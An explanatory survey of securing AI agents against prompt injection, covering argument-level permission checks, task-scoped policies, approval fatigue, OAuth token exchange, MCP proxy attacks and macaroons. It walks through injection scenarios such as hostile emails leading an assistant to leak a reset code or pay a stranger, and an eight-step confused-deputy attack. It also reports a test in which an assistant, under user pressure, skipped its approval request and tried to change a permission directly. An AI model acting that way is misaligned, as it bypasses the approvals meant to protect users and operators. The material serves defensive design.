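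*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) turns a similar idea into a mathematical definition for agents that fix their plan first. It compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the reference agent would not also reveal. In one example, a user has authorized an assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who emails the assistant an order to send the calendar gains nothing extra, because an ordinary meeting request would have worked. An email that gets the assistant to include a password reset code counts as a leak, because the reference agent never sends the code. The definition covers only leaks of information, so it does not apply to wrong actions that reveal nothing, such as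 a misdirected payment.

### Why "send email" is too coarse

The assistant sent the reset code using a permission it needed for its job. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out the same weakness in controls that only switch a service on or off. If outgoing mail is allowed at all, injected text can lead the agent to send sensitive data in a plausible email.

A capability to reply to one person in one thread is much narrower, and it stops the assistant from writing to a stranger, but it does not restrict what the reply contains. CaMeL's reader tags address this by letting a policy check whether the recipients are allowed to see each piece of the message. A sound design for email therefore needs both the narrow capability and the tags.

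Human approvals raise the same question of how much one approval covers. Dongol analyses an assistant that needs its user, Alice, to approve each outgoing message. In one version, her approval permits the next "send" call whatever its arguments. A hostile email gets the model to send private data after Alice has approved her reply but before the reply goes out. The injected message uses up the approval, so her reply is never sent. In the second version, she approves the exact message, and an injected call succeeds only if it would send the same text. Dongol proves that this version is secure against an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages. An attacker who can also time them may still learn whether the private data matches the approved reply, which is a far smaller leak.

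### When the plan must come before the reading

Separating the planner from the text rules out tasks whose steps are in the text. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of the approach. A user can't ask such an agent to follow the set-up instructions in a project's README file, or to do what a customer's latest email requests, because the planner would have to read them to know what to do. Fides, a related system, consults its planner again after every step but hides the tools' results from it, so it has the same limitation.

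Open-ended repair work is also harder to plan in advance. An engineer who asks an agent to find out why last night's payments failed expects it to read the error messages and choose its next step accordingly. The planner could write a branch for each cause it anticipates, but not for one it didn't expect. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* reports that agents that planned without observing the computer completed fewer tasks than agents that used the same models but observed it as they worked.

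The policy can also block tasks that are easy to plan. If a user asks the agent to "reply to everyone who asked for a quote", a planner can write a loop that drafts and sends a reply to each person. But the addresses come from the emails, so a rule that recipients must come from the user blocks every reply. The company has to relax the rule for this task, perhaps by letting the agent reply only within an existing thread.

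A designer can also take away an agent's dangerous tools as soon as it reads anything untrusted. For agents that fix their plan first, Dongol proves that this prevents any leak that the reference agent wouldn't also have, provided that the system withdraws every tool an injection could call and never gives one back. The result holds against an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. The proof covers models that obey each hostile instruction with a single call, on a schedule that doesn't depend on the secrets. If the agent reads an email containing an injection, then a secret, and only then loses the ability to send, the injected call can send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. The restriction also stops an agent from answering an untrusted email after reading it. Dongol adds that a system that denied every call would also meet this security condition,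 so a designer has to check separately that the agent still completes its tasks.

Judgements about text are a harder case. The recruiter's system can follow a fixed plan and score each CV with a separate model, so that a hidden instruction in one CV can't change another candidate's score. The instruction can still change the score of the candidate who wrote it, and neither a reference nor a tag can prevent that.

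Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept these losses. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models probably can't give reliable safety guarantees, so they restrict agents to particular kinds of task.

Splitting a job in two recovers some of what a fixed plan gives up. The invoice assistant could first read the inbox without any payment capability and show the bookkeeper a list of invoices that seem to be due. She would then select the ones to pay, and each selection would create a capability to pay that supplier that amount, much as picking a file in a dialog gives Word access to it. If the stranger's invoice fools her, she has chosen and authorised the payment herself. This is ordinary fraud, and the company needs the same defences against it as it did before it had an assistant.

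## How narrowly can an agent's permissions be drawn?

The capability to pay Harbour Paper covered one supplier, one payment, a maximum amount and a deadline. Many companies instead connect a model to tools they already have and then try to limit what it can do with them. This table lists the levels at which they can set limits. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the first four. The last column gives the risk that remains if a company sets limits at that level alone.

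| Level | Question | A narrow setting for the invoice assistant | What a misled assistant could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which tools can the model call at all? | Read the inbox and pay, but not edit the supplier register | Pay anyone any amount |
| Call | May it make this call now? | Pay only after the bookkeeper has asked for payments | Pay anyone while that request is open |
| Arguments | Which values may it use? | Registered suppliers only, up to $2,000 | Pay the wrong supplier, or too much |
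| Data returned | How much does a tool send back? | This week's invoices, not the whole inbox | Leak this week's invoices |
| Duration | How long does the permission last? | Until the assistant has paid this batch | Misuse the permission before then |

*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call from keeping privilege minimal over a whole run. For example, a check may rightly allow a payment on Monday, while the permission for it remains in place until Thursday, when no task needs it. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, calls this problem "lingering authority" and describes PORTICO, a system that addresses it by issuing time-limited tokens and withdrawing each one as soon as its subtask ends.

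### What common frameworks check by default

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited three sets of tools for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He read fixed versions of their public code to see whether the software checks the argument values in a model's tool call against a rule before running it, and refuses the call if the check fails or no rule exists. By default, all three limit the tool list, but none checks the argument values.

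LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool the model requests by name, usually check the format of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but these can't reliably block it. Developers can also require human approval, but they have to add that step. LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model and raises no security alert.

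Stripe's toolkit lets developers choose which actions to expose, and a restricted key can narrow them further. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, currency, customer and redirect address the model wrote.

The audit covered only public code, so Stripe's remote service may make checks that the audit didn't find. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call the missing checks vulnerabilities, because the documented designs leave them to the developer. That is partly reasonable, since LangChain can't know which suppliers a company deals with. But LangChain could refuse to run a payment tool until the developer supplies a rule.

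Mellafe Zuvic calls limiting the tool list "capability gating", but the term does not refer to capabilities in Hardy's sense. A payment tool on the list doesn't restrict the payee, so the model can specify any account and the software will pay it using the company's ambient authority.

### One refund, five checks

ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own control, checks argument values between the model and the tools. Suppose the company also runs a support assistant that can issue refunds, and a customer returns a $60 lamp. The model writes a refund call with a destination account and an amount. Before any conversation starts, the operator has written a policy that lists the refund tool, the allowed destinations and a $500 ceiling. ScopeGate then works through five steps:

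1. **Scope.** It looks for the refund tool in the policy. A tool that the policy doesn't list, or whose name the model has misspelled, fails here.
2. **Authorization.** It compares each restricted argument with the list of allowed values. If a message in the support queue has persuaded the model to use a stranger's account, the call fails here.
3. **Money ceiling.** It requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and $500. The $60 passes, while $5,000 or a piece of text fails.
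4. **Idempotency.** It requires an idempotency key, a unique label for one operation that helps a payment service recognise a repeat. The key must come from the software around the model, so the model can't invent one.
5. **Default deny.** It allows the call only if every earlier check has passed, and treats any error as a refusal.

The published algorithm checks each argument separately, but the right destination for a refund depends on which order the customer is returning. Allowing refunds to any customer's account would let the assistant send the refund for one customer's lamp to another customer. The $500 ceiling would also allow a $450 refund for the $60 lamp. The company could fix both problems by giving the refund tool a single argument, the original payment, and having ordinary software look up the card and the amount paid.

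In Mellafe Zuvic's own tests, which used simulated payments, ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized attempts by an attacking model. Over its 40 rounds, that model also made nine malformed calls and two harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test for overblocking, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

These results are better evidence of whether the code applies a policy correctly than of whether a company would write a good one. The ten legitimate calls are especially weak evidence, because if ScopeGate wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls, ten independent calls would still all pass about one time in 18.

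### Limits for a single task

ScopeGate's policy stays the same for the whole conversation, whatever the user asks for, so it can allow actions the user hasn't authorized. In an example from *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a company caps payments at $500, but a user who asks an agent to pay $100 has not authorized it to pay $499.

Agents often hold more permission than their tasks need. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are packages that add abilities to an agent, and found that 6,590 went beyond the user's task. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, argues that companies typically give an agent every credential its role might need, and that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have. Excess permission can matter even without an attacker. Rashidi reports that, in one measurement, coding agents took harmless but unrequested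 actions at rates of up to 17.1 per cent.

Several research systems set limits for each task, in quite different ways.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a policy from the user's request and the list of tools. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments, and ordinary software checks every call. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the policy. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes allowing the tools for both.

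**MiniScope**, by Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, works with scopes, the named bundles of permissions that services such as Gmail already offer to outside applications. The agent submits a plan of tool calls, and MiniScope looks for the smallest set of scopes that covers them:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), so that every planned call has at least one granted scope that permits it.

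Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope requests scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of operations v permits. The user then approves or refuses the request.

Calculating the narrowest set of scopes is hard because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations can be authorized in more than one way. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes instead, the commercial models found the best set 70–83 per cent of the time and the open models 20–34 per cent. The researchers also found that ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough for the tools it offered.

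*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) asks whether there is always a single smallest set of permissions, and notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this. One scope might let an agent read every calendar while another lets it read and edit a single calendar, so neither contains the other. MiniScope's default cost function counts operations and ignores how sensitive they are, although a developer can replace it. MiniScope also treats scopes that permit the same operations as equivalent, so it does not distinguish read access to public events from read access to the user's own events.

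*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) first uses each tool's code and usage records to work out what the tool does. It then narrows the available tools at each step and checks the calls while the agent runs. The first stage matters because a permission to "read an invoice" allows whatever the underlying tool can do.

PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues propose, has each service work out which calls the user's task implies. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi card balance from a Chase account if the balance is above $1,000. The user signs the text of the task. A model at each service translates it into a short program, which ordinary software turns into a rule. When Citi reports a balance of $1,200, it signs the figure so that the agent can't alter it. Chase checks the signature and accepts a payment of exactly $300 to Citi. If a malicious web page gets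 the agent to request $301, Chase asks the user first.

| System | Who or what sets the limits | Checks argument values? | Measured security | Measured cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | The operator, in advance | Yes | Allowed 0 of 48 prepared attacks and 0 of 29 attempts by an adaptive attacker | Refused 0 of 10 legitimate calls |
| Progent | A model proposes, and an approver accepts any wider permission | Yes | Attack success on AgentDojo was 1.0%, against 39.9% without Progent. On ASB, another benchmark, it was 3.9%, against 70.3% | Little change in completed tasks, and 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval |
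| MiniScope | A solver, from the agent's plan, with the user's approval | No | No test of attack success | Simulated users confirmed 18–60% of requests |
| AgenTRIM | Software that filters tools at each step | It validates calls | A substantial fall in attack success on AgentDojo | Task performance stayed high |
| PAuth | Each service, from the signed task | Yes, including calculated values | Stopped all 634 altered or unrelated calls | 29 of 100 tasks, as first worded, needed extra approval |

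These results can't be used to rank the systems, because each was tested differently. MiniScope measures how small a set of permissions is, and acknowledges that it allows an attack that uses the same permissions with different arguments. In PAuth's evaluation, "blocked" means that the service asked the user, so the protection depends on the user's answer. Sharma and colleagues also constructed the bad calls themselves, by changing a payee or an amount or by skipping a condition. This tests the check on each call thoroughly, but is weaker evidence of what happens when a user signs a task that contains a mistake.

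### Proposing a change and committing it

Mellafe Zuvic objects to letting a model update an approved list from emails, and the same objection applies to the whole policy. No part of the policy may come from a model's output, even when the operator writes it in advance. Progent and PAuth break this rule because a model writes their policies. They try to stay safe by having something other than the model decide whether its proposed permissions take effect.

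Progent separates proposing from deciding most explicitly. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. When the model proposes a new policy P′, a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, tests whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If the new policy only removes permissions, Progent applies it automatically. If it would allow any call that the old policy didn't, an approver has to accept it. The approver can be a person or a fixed rule, such as one that refuses every expansion. In the example, adding the Slack tool needs approval, but restricting it to messages to Alice does not. If a malicious email then persuades the model to propose a tool for sending email, the solver detects the expansion.

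Shi and colleagues obtained their main result, a fall in attack success to 1.0 per cent, with an approver that accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver's test prevented nothing in those runs, so the improvement came from the policies the model wrote and the checks on each call. The first policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success fell to zero.

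*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because malicious text in a tool's result may lead its updates to loosen the limits on the agent's permissions. This concern is fair when the approver accepts every update, but with careful review an expansion can't take effect unnoticed.

A change that only removes permissions can also do harm. Suppose the first policy lets the invoice assistant pay any account, because the bookkeeper named no suppliers. The stranger's email then leads the model to propose a policy that allows payments only to the stranger's account. This policy is narrower, so Progent's rule would apply it without asking anyone. The first policy already allowed payments to the stranger, but now the assistant can pay no one else. Automatic narrowing is therefore safe only if the starting policy is already acceptable.

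*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets a ceiling on a task's permissions before any text from the code repository or any tool output is available. CapScope starts from a prediction of the permissions the task will need, which ordinary software validates and turns into the ceiling. Agents that the first one starts can receive only permissions within that ceiling. A malicious file read later can't raise it, but a poor prediction may leave it too high or too low.

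### Turning "handle my invoices" into a policy

The bookkeeper's request may contain no malicious text and still be too vague to define a policy. "Handle" could mean pay, file or dispute, and the request includes no supplier or amount. A model given only these words must either allow payments to anyone or allow none. If it reads the inbox to fill in the gaps, the policy will depend partly on the stranger's email.

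In PAuth's evaluation, the original wording of 71 of the 100 benchmark tasks was specific enough for the services to authorize every call. The other 29 pointed to a file or left out a detail. One, for example, asked the agent to update next month's rent payment without giving the new rent. All 100 worked after the researchers supplied the missing details, but rewording requests this way is the hard part. PAuth assumes that the final task is unambiguous and that the user reads it carefully before signing.

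The company could divide the work so that no model grants a permission. This plan borrows Noyan's idea of combining a ceiling for each role with a classifier that identifies the type of task:

1. The operator writes a ceiling for all invoice work. The assistant may pay registered suppliers up to $2,000 each and may not edit the register.
2. A model that has seen only the bookkeeper's request chooses between task types that the operator has written, such as "file invoices" and "pay invoices that are due". If the choice is unclear, it asks her.
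3. Ordinary software looks up open purchase orders and lists each supplier with the amount the company agreed to pay.
4. The bookkeeper sees one summary, such as "pay up to six suppliers, at most $8,400 in total, by Friday", along with the names, and approves it.
5. Software outside the model enforces the list. An invoice with no matching order goes back to her.

Under this plan, an email can't add a payee, and a wrong choice in the second step stays within the ceiling. But the plan relies on the purchase orders being trustworthy. If another assistant creates them from incoming emails, the stranger can still get onto the list. Mellafe Zuvic's rule covers this case because it excludes policy data that comes from a model, even indirectly. The plan also works only where good records exist, and a small firm that orders by telephone has no list to look up.

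A policy written without a model can still be wrong. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in his survey assumes an honest policy author, and that none deals with mistakes in the policy itself. ShellSieve, one of the studies he reviewed, tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub and found 69.0 to 98.6 per cent of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Lists of forbidden actions are a particularly weak form of policy because the author has to think of every dangerous variant. ScopeGate and Progent refuse anything that no rule allows, so an omission usually blocks legitimate work instead of letting a dangerous action through.

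### Refusals and tired approvers

Permissions that block needed work also weaken security, because people who can't get their jobs done widen the permissions. Surapani and colleagues ask evaluators to measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users, as well as attacks. The usual remedy for a wrongful refusal is to ask a person for approval, but a person who gets too many requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

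Sharma and colleagues argue that users can't realistically check a stream of low-level calls, so they switch on automatic approval. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on users. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public misuse reports across 13 agent frameworks. The review found that agents routinely offered a choice between unrestricted file access and constant requests for approval.

Zhu and colleagues simulated the burden of confirmation prompts over three months of Gmail use, or about 500 requests. At confirmation rates of 18 to 60 per cent, a user would see 90 to 300 prompts, or one to three a day. The simulated users were fixed rules and a language model, which don't get tired or distracted, so the simulation doesn't show whether people would find this manageable. One simulated user always chose "always allow" and soon stopped seeing prompts, because the agent then had permanent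 access to everything it had requested. A low number of prompts can therefore result from either a well-designed policy or a lack of effective limits.

The content of each permission prompt also matters. In one of MiniScope's examples, a user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope requests full access to Gmail, which covers sending and deleting. The user notices and refuses, which prevents the deletion but also blocks the reply. A prompt that named the recipient and listed the deletion separately would have let the user approve the reply and reject the deletion.

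PAuth has the user approve the whole task at once. In its benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five, so approving each call would have required many more decisions, some about intermediate figures the user had never seen. A single approval is easier to review carefully, but a mistake in it affects every later call. Each service also receives the text of the task, so the bank would learn why the bookkeeper is paying.

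For agents that change files, another option is YoloFS, the design proposed in the review of misuse reports. It holds an agent's changes in a staging area and can restore earlier versions, so people can correct mistakes afterwards and approve less in advance. This works better for a document folder than for a bank account, because an attacker may already have withdrawn the money.

### Permitted calls that do harm together

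*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) argues that guardrails on individual tools can't address the risks that arise when agents chain tools. The invoice assistant might have permission to read supplier contracts and to answer suppliers' emails. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they let it send one supplier's prices to a competitor. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) analysed three scenarios and also found that risks compound when an agent combines its abilities.

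A series of identical calls can cause the same problem. ScopeGate's algorithm compares each amount with the ceiling but keeps no running total. With a $500 limit per refund, a misled support assistant could issue twenty refunds of $450, and each would pass as long as it had its own idempotency key. Surapani and colleagues call limits on accumulated effects "aggregation bounds" and identify these limits and run-time enforcement as the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

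An operator can easily cap the total amount an agent refunds, for example by allowing $3,000 a day and sending any further refunds to a person. Choosing the right cap is harder, since a product recall could produce hundreds of genuine refunds in a morning. Limiting the information an agent gives out is harder still, because ten harmless answers may together reveal something that none reveals alone, and software can't add them up as it adds dollars.

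Noyan's design bans particular combinations of permissions, but listing them by hand soon becomes impractical. Gmail alone has 79 operations in Zhu and colleagues' data, which gives 3,081 pairs and 79,079 groups of three. A company would do better to group tools into a few classes, such as "reads confidential data" and "sends data outside the company", and require a person's approval before any run uses both. This rule would also interrupt an assistant that reads a contract and then sends an unrelated reply. Tags like CaMeL's, which follow each piece of data, could distinguish that reply from one that leaks the contract.

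Dangerous combinations of permissions can also span several agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) analyses, at the design stage, how permissions held by different agents in an organisation may combine. Suppose one assistant can add suppliers to the register and another can pay registered suppliers. Neither can pay a stranger alone, but a single false email read by both could lead the first to register the stranger and the second to pay. The payment would pass a check on the second assistant, because the supplier is approved and the amount is below the limit. Analysing both sets of permissions together could reveal the risk before any email arrives, and the company could then require a person to confirm each new supplier.

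## In whose name should an agent present credentials?

A service outside the company can't see the policies that limit an agent, so it has to decide whether to allow a request based only on the request and its credential. The credential therefore determines whether the service can tell an agent from a person, whose permissions it checks, and what it logs.

Companies mostly choose between three arrangements. The agent can use a shared service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. It can log in as the user. Or it can identify itself and name the user it is acting for.

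### One request for a dashboard

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a fictional employee, Emily, who asks her company's assistant for view access to the Acme usage dashboard the day before a customer review. Emily works on the Acme account, so she may request access, but only an approver can grant it. While she waits, she tells the assistant that the dashboard's owner is out and asks it to just give her access. In the real test that inspired the example, a tester told an assistant that the owner was out and the deadline was tomorrow. The assistant skipped the request it was built to file and tried to change the permission directly.

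Suppose the assistant uses a shared administrator account. The analytics application accepts the administrator credential, so Emily gets access without approval. An employee with no connection to Acme could have got access the same way. The log records only the shared account, so it doesn't show who wanted the access or whether anyone approved it.

If the assistant uses Emily's own login, the application checks her permissions and refuses the request, because she can't grant access. This is an improvement, but the application can't distinguish the assistant from Emily, so the assistant can do everything she can. Suppose Omar, who owns the dashboard, uses the same assistant, and it reads a message asking him to add a viewer. If the assistant adds the viewer, the application will accept the change as Omar's own.

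If the assistant presents its own credentials and names the user it is acting for, the application receives both identities and can require both to have permission. Under that rule, it accepts Emily's access request because she and the assistant are both allowed to submit one. It refuses the direct change, even when Omar is the user, because the assistant isn't allowed to make it.

| | Shared administrator account | Borrowed login | Agent on behalf of a named user |
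|---|---|---|---|
| Caller the application sees | An administrator | The user | The assistant, acting for the user |
| Permissions it can check | The administrator's | The user's | Both |
| Assistant tries to add Emily at her request | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Assistant tries to add Emily while working for Omar | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Name in the log | The service account | The user | Both |

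Acting as itself is the best of the three for an assistant that serves people, but it requires more from the application, which must recognise the assistant and have rules for it. In the article's design, the assistant's connection can only check access, and a separate provisioning service has permission to change it. That service takes the account, dashboard and access level from the approved record, ignores anything the assistant writes, and rechecks that Emily is eligible.

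Agents that use their customers' logins are already causing disputes between companies. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, from making purchases on its site. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself as an agent and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta replied that the credentials go into secure storage that the model never reads. This would stop the model from leaking a password, but Amazon still couldn't tell a customer's purchase from Muse's. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026), which announces a product meant to solve this problem, notes that when an order goes wrong, the logs will show the customer as responsible.

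### Putting two names in one token

OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, lets a user authorize an application to use a service without giving the application their password. The application, called the *client*, sends the user to an *authorization server*. If the user consents, the server issues an *access token*, a credential that the client presents to the service.

A token's *scope* is a list of strings such as "dashboards:read", and each service defines what its strings mean. Scopes can combine in ways the client doesn't need. If the assistant requests read and write access to both the analytics application and the billing system, the request covers all four combinations, including writing to billing.

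An ordinary token need not name the agent as a separate party. *Token exchange*, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define, can add it. The assistant sends the authorization server one or two existing tokens and asks for a new one. These are the fields that matter:

| Field | Required? | Content in Emily's case |
|---|---|---|
| `subject_token` | Yes | Proof of Emily's identity |
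| `actor_token` | No | Proof of the assistant's identity |
| `resource` | No | The analytics application's address |
| `scope` | No | Permission to submit access requests |

A simplified version of the new token might contain:

```
sub:   emily
act:   company-assistant
aud:   https://analytics.example.com
scope: access:request
```

The `sub` field names the subject, Emily, and `act` names the actor, the assistant. The audience field, `aud`, names the service that should accept the token.

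Jones and colleagues call this arrangement *delegation*. The standard also permits *impersonation*, in which the new token names only Emily and the service can't tell the assistant from her. The `actor_token` is optional, and the authorization server decides whether to issue a token with both names. A company can therefore adopt token exchange and still issue tokens that don't identify the assistant.

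The exchange also doesn't link the new token closely to the old one, so if the company revokes Emily's original token, the assistant's token may keep working unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on. Short token lifetimes limit the problem, and the token in the standard's example lasts one minute.

Services also lack an agreed way to record the actor. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes one because existing specifications don't represent delegated actors consistently across common token types. His draft has no official standing yet. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the OAuth working group spent September examining whether some of its old assumptions still hold for software agents, and warns that the proposals under discussion are not yet standards.

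### One action on one resource

The scope in Emily's token would let the assistant request access to any dashboard. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a field called `authorization_details` for finer limits. Their example of something that scopes can't express is permission to transfer 45 euros to Merchant A. For Emily, the field might contain:

```
type:       dashboard_access_request
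actions:    submit
identifier: acme-usage
privileges: view
```

Only `type` is mandatory, and it determines which other fields the request may contain. The authorization server must refuse a type it doesn't know. It shows the request to the user for consent and then attaches the approved details to the token. A payment request can name the amount and the recipient's account number, which makes it close to the capability to pay Harbour Paper. But if the invoice assistant takes the account number from the stranger's email, the token will authorize a payment to the wrong account unless the bookkeeper notices the number on the consent page.

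Two requests of this kind are hard to compare because permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore provide no general test for whether a new request is for more access than an earlier one, so each service needs its own rule. Clients also have no standard way to find out which types a service accepts. Zehavi (2026) proposes one in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*.

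These standards can record that Emily delegated one action to the assistant, but the company has to decide what she is entitled to delegate, and the application has to enforce that decision.

### How someone else can reuse Emily's consent

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting language models to outside services. An *MCP server* offers tools, and an *MCP client*, part of the software around the model, calls them. Some MCP servers are *proxies*, which pass requests on to another company's service.

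The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy flaw in such proxies that involves no language model at all. Four conditions make it possible:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID, a *static client ID*, whenever it deals with the other company's authorization server.
- The proxy lets any MCP client register with it automatically and receive an ID of its own.
- The other company's authorization server stores a cookie in the user's browser after the first consent.
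- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each MCP client separately.

Suppose Emily's assistant reaches the analytics application through a proxy like this. The attack works as follows:

1. Emily connects her assistant and approves the proxy on the analytics company's consent page.
2. The analytics company stores a cookie in her browser, recording her consent for the proxy's client ID.
3. An attacker registers a client of his own with the proxy, giving a return address that he controls. He sends Emily a link that starts a new authorization request for his client.
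4. Emily clicks the link, and her browser sends the cookie along.
5. The analytics company's server recognises the proxy's client ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent page.
6. The proxy finishes the process by sending an authorization code, which a client can trade for a token, to the attacker's address.
7. The attacker trades the code for an access token to the proxy.
8. He uses the proxy to reach the analytics application as Emily.

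Emily consented to her assistant's use of the proxy, but the cookie records only that she approved the proxy. The analytics company sees one client where there are two, so it can't tell that a different party is now making the request. The proxy is the deputy, since it has authority to act for Emily at the analytics company and ends up using that authority for the attacker.

To prevent this, the proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before contacting the analytics company. Its consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the tokens. The proxy must not set its own cookie for the request until Emily has approved the client, or an attacker could send her a link that skips the consent page.

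The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a proxy with a static client ID to obtain user consent "for each dynamically registered client". The protocol's current specification, dated 28 July 2026, deprecates dynamic registration but keeps it for authorization servers that don't support the replacement. The confused deputy attack still applies to proxies that allow dynamic registration.

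### Why an MCP server may not pass a token on

A proxy could also forward the token from Emily's assistant unchanged to the analytics application, a practice called *token passthrough*. If the proxy doesn't check which service the token was issued for, it may accept one that an attacker obtained from a different service. The analytics application may then treat the token as if the proxy had already checked it. Its log may also name the wrong caller, and limits that the proxy should have applied may never take effect.

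The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires servers to accept only tokens valid for their own resources, and they "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". Under its security considerations, a server that calls another service "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client" and has to use a separate token from that service's authorization server. The client must name the MCP server in the `resource` field whenever it requests a token.

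*Token Audience Validation and Security Compliance* describes how one project found this flaw in its own software, which connects agents to the file-sharing platform Nextcloud. The MCP server had been sending its own tokens directly to Nextcloud. The developers planned to remove every path that did this and to support two alternatives. By default, a token would name both the MCP server and Nextcloud as audiences. Optionally, the server could exchange the first token for one meant only for Nextcloud. The exchange is safer because a stolen token that names both audiences can be used at either one. If the default mode uses the same token in both places, it also fits poorly with the July wording, which calls for a separate one.

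Not every MCP server follows these rules. Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the client are supposed to get their credentials from their environment instead. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up with the revisions.

### Tokens that can only get narrower

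With token exchange, the assistant has to ask the authorization server each time it wants a narrower token. A *macaroon* is a token that its holder can narrow without asking anyone. Any holder can add a restriction, called a *caveat*, but nobody can remove one. Biscuit, a newer format, has the same property.

Macaroons get this property from a chain of signatures. The service has a secret key k and creates a token with the identifier id. HMAC is a function that combines a key and a message into a short signature, from which nobody can work back to the key. With two caveats, the chain is:

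s₀ = HMAC(k, id)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "dashboard is acme-usage")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "view only")

The holder passes on the identifier, the caveats and only the latest signature, s₂. The recipient can use s₂ as the key for another caveat, but can't recover s₁ and so can't drop "view only". The service uses k to recalculate the chain, compares the result with s₂ and checks that the request meets every caveat.

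If Emily's assistant passes a token like this to a charting tool, the tool can view only one dashboard, even if it is compromised. But the assistant still has its own, wider token, which it could misuse if it is misled. The software should therefore add the caveats for Emily's task before the assistant gets the token.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) combines attenuation with tokens that work only for the program they were issued to. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised helper could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when it received the same broad token as the main agent. The broad token covers every action in their simulation, so the ratio doesn't predict what a real company would gain. Dantuluri and Sundi also sell a product in this area. Their analysis of the July MCP specification is easier to check. They find that MCP ties tokens to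 particular servers but doesn't require authority to narrow as one program passes it to the next.

### Does holding a token prove that its use continues the request?

Suppose Omar has separately authorized the assistant to add viewers to the Acme dashboard, and the assistant still has his token when Emily asks for access. If the assistant uses Omar's token to add her, the analytics application receives a valid token for that action on that dashboard and accepts the call.

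*Proof-of-Continuity* treats this as a general weakness of checks based on possession. It describes each use of authority by its operation o, its resource r and its *lineage* ℓ, the chain of steps that led to it. A check based only on possession depends only on o and r, so it must give the same answer whether Omar or Emily asks the assistant to add a viewer. Binding the token to the assistant's own key doesn't help, because the assistant is the token's rightful holder in both cases.

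The proposed remedy has two conditions. As before, C₀ is what the requester is entitled to cause, and Cᵢ is the authority available at step i. A move to the next step is valid only if:

- evidence shows that the new step continues the previous one;
- Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, so the new step has no authority that the previous one lacked.

The second condition prevents any later step from using anything outside C₀. Emily's C₀ contains the right to request access but not to grant it, so the assistant can't validly use Omar's token in her request, even though it holds the token.

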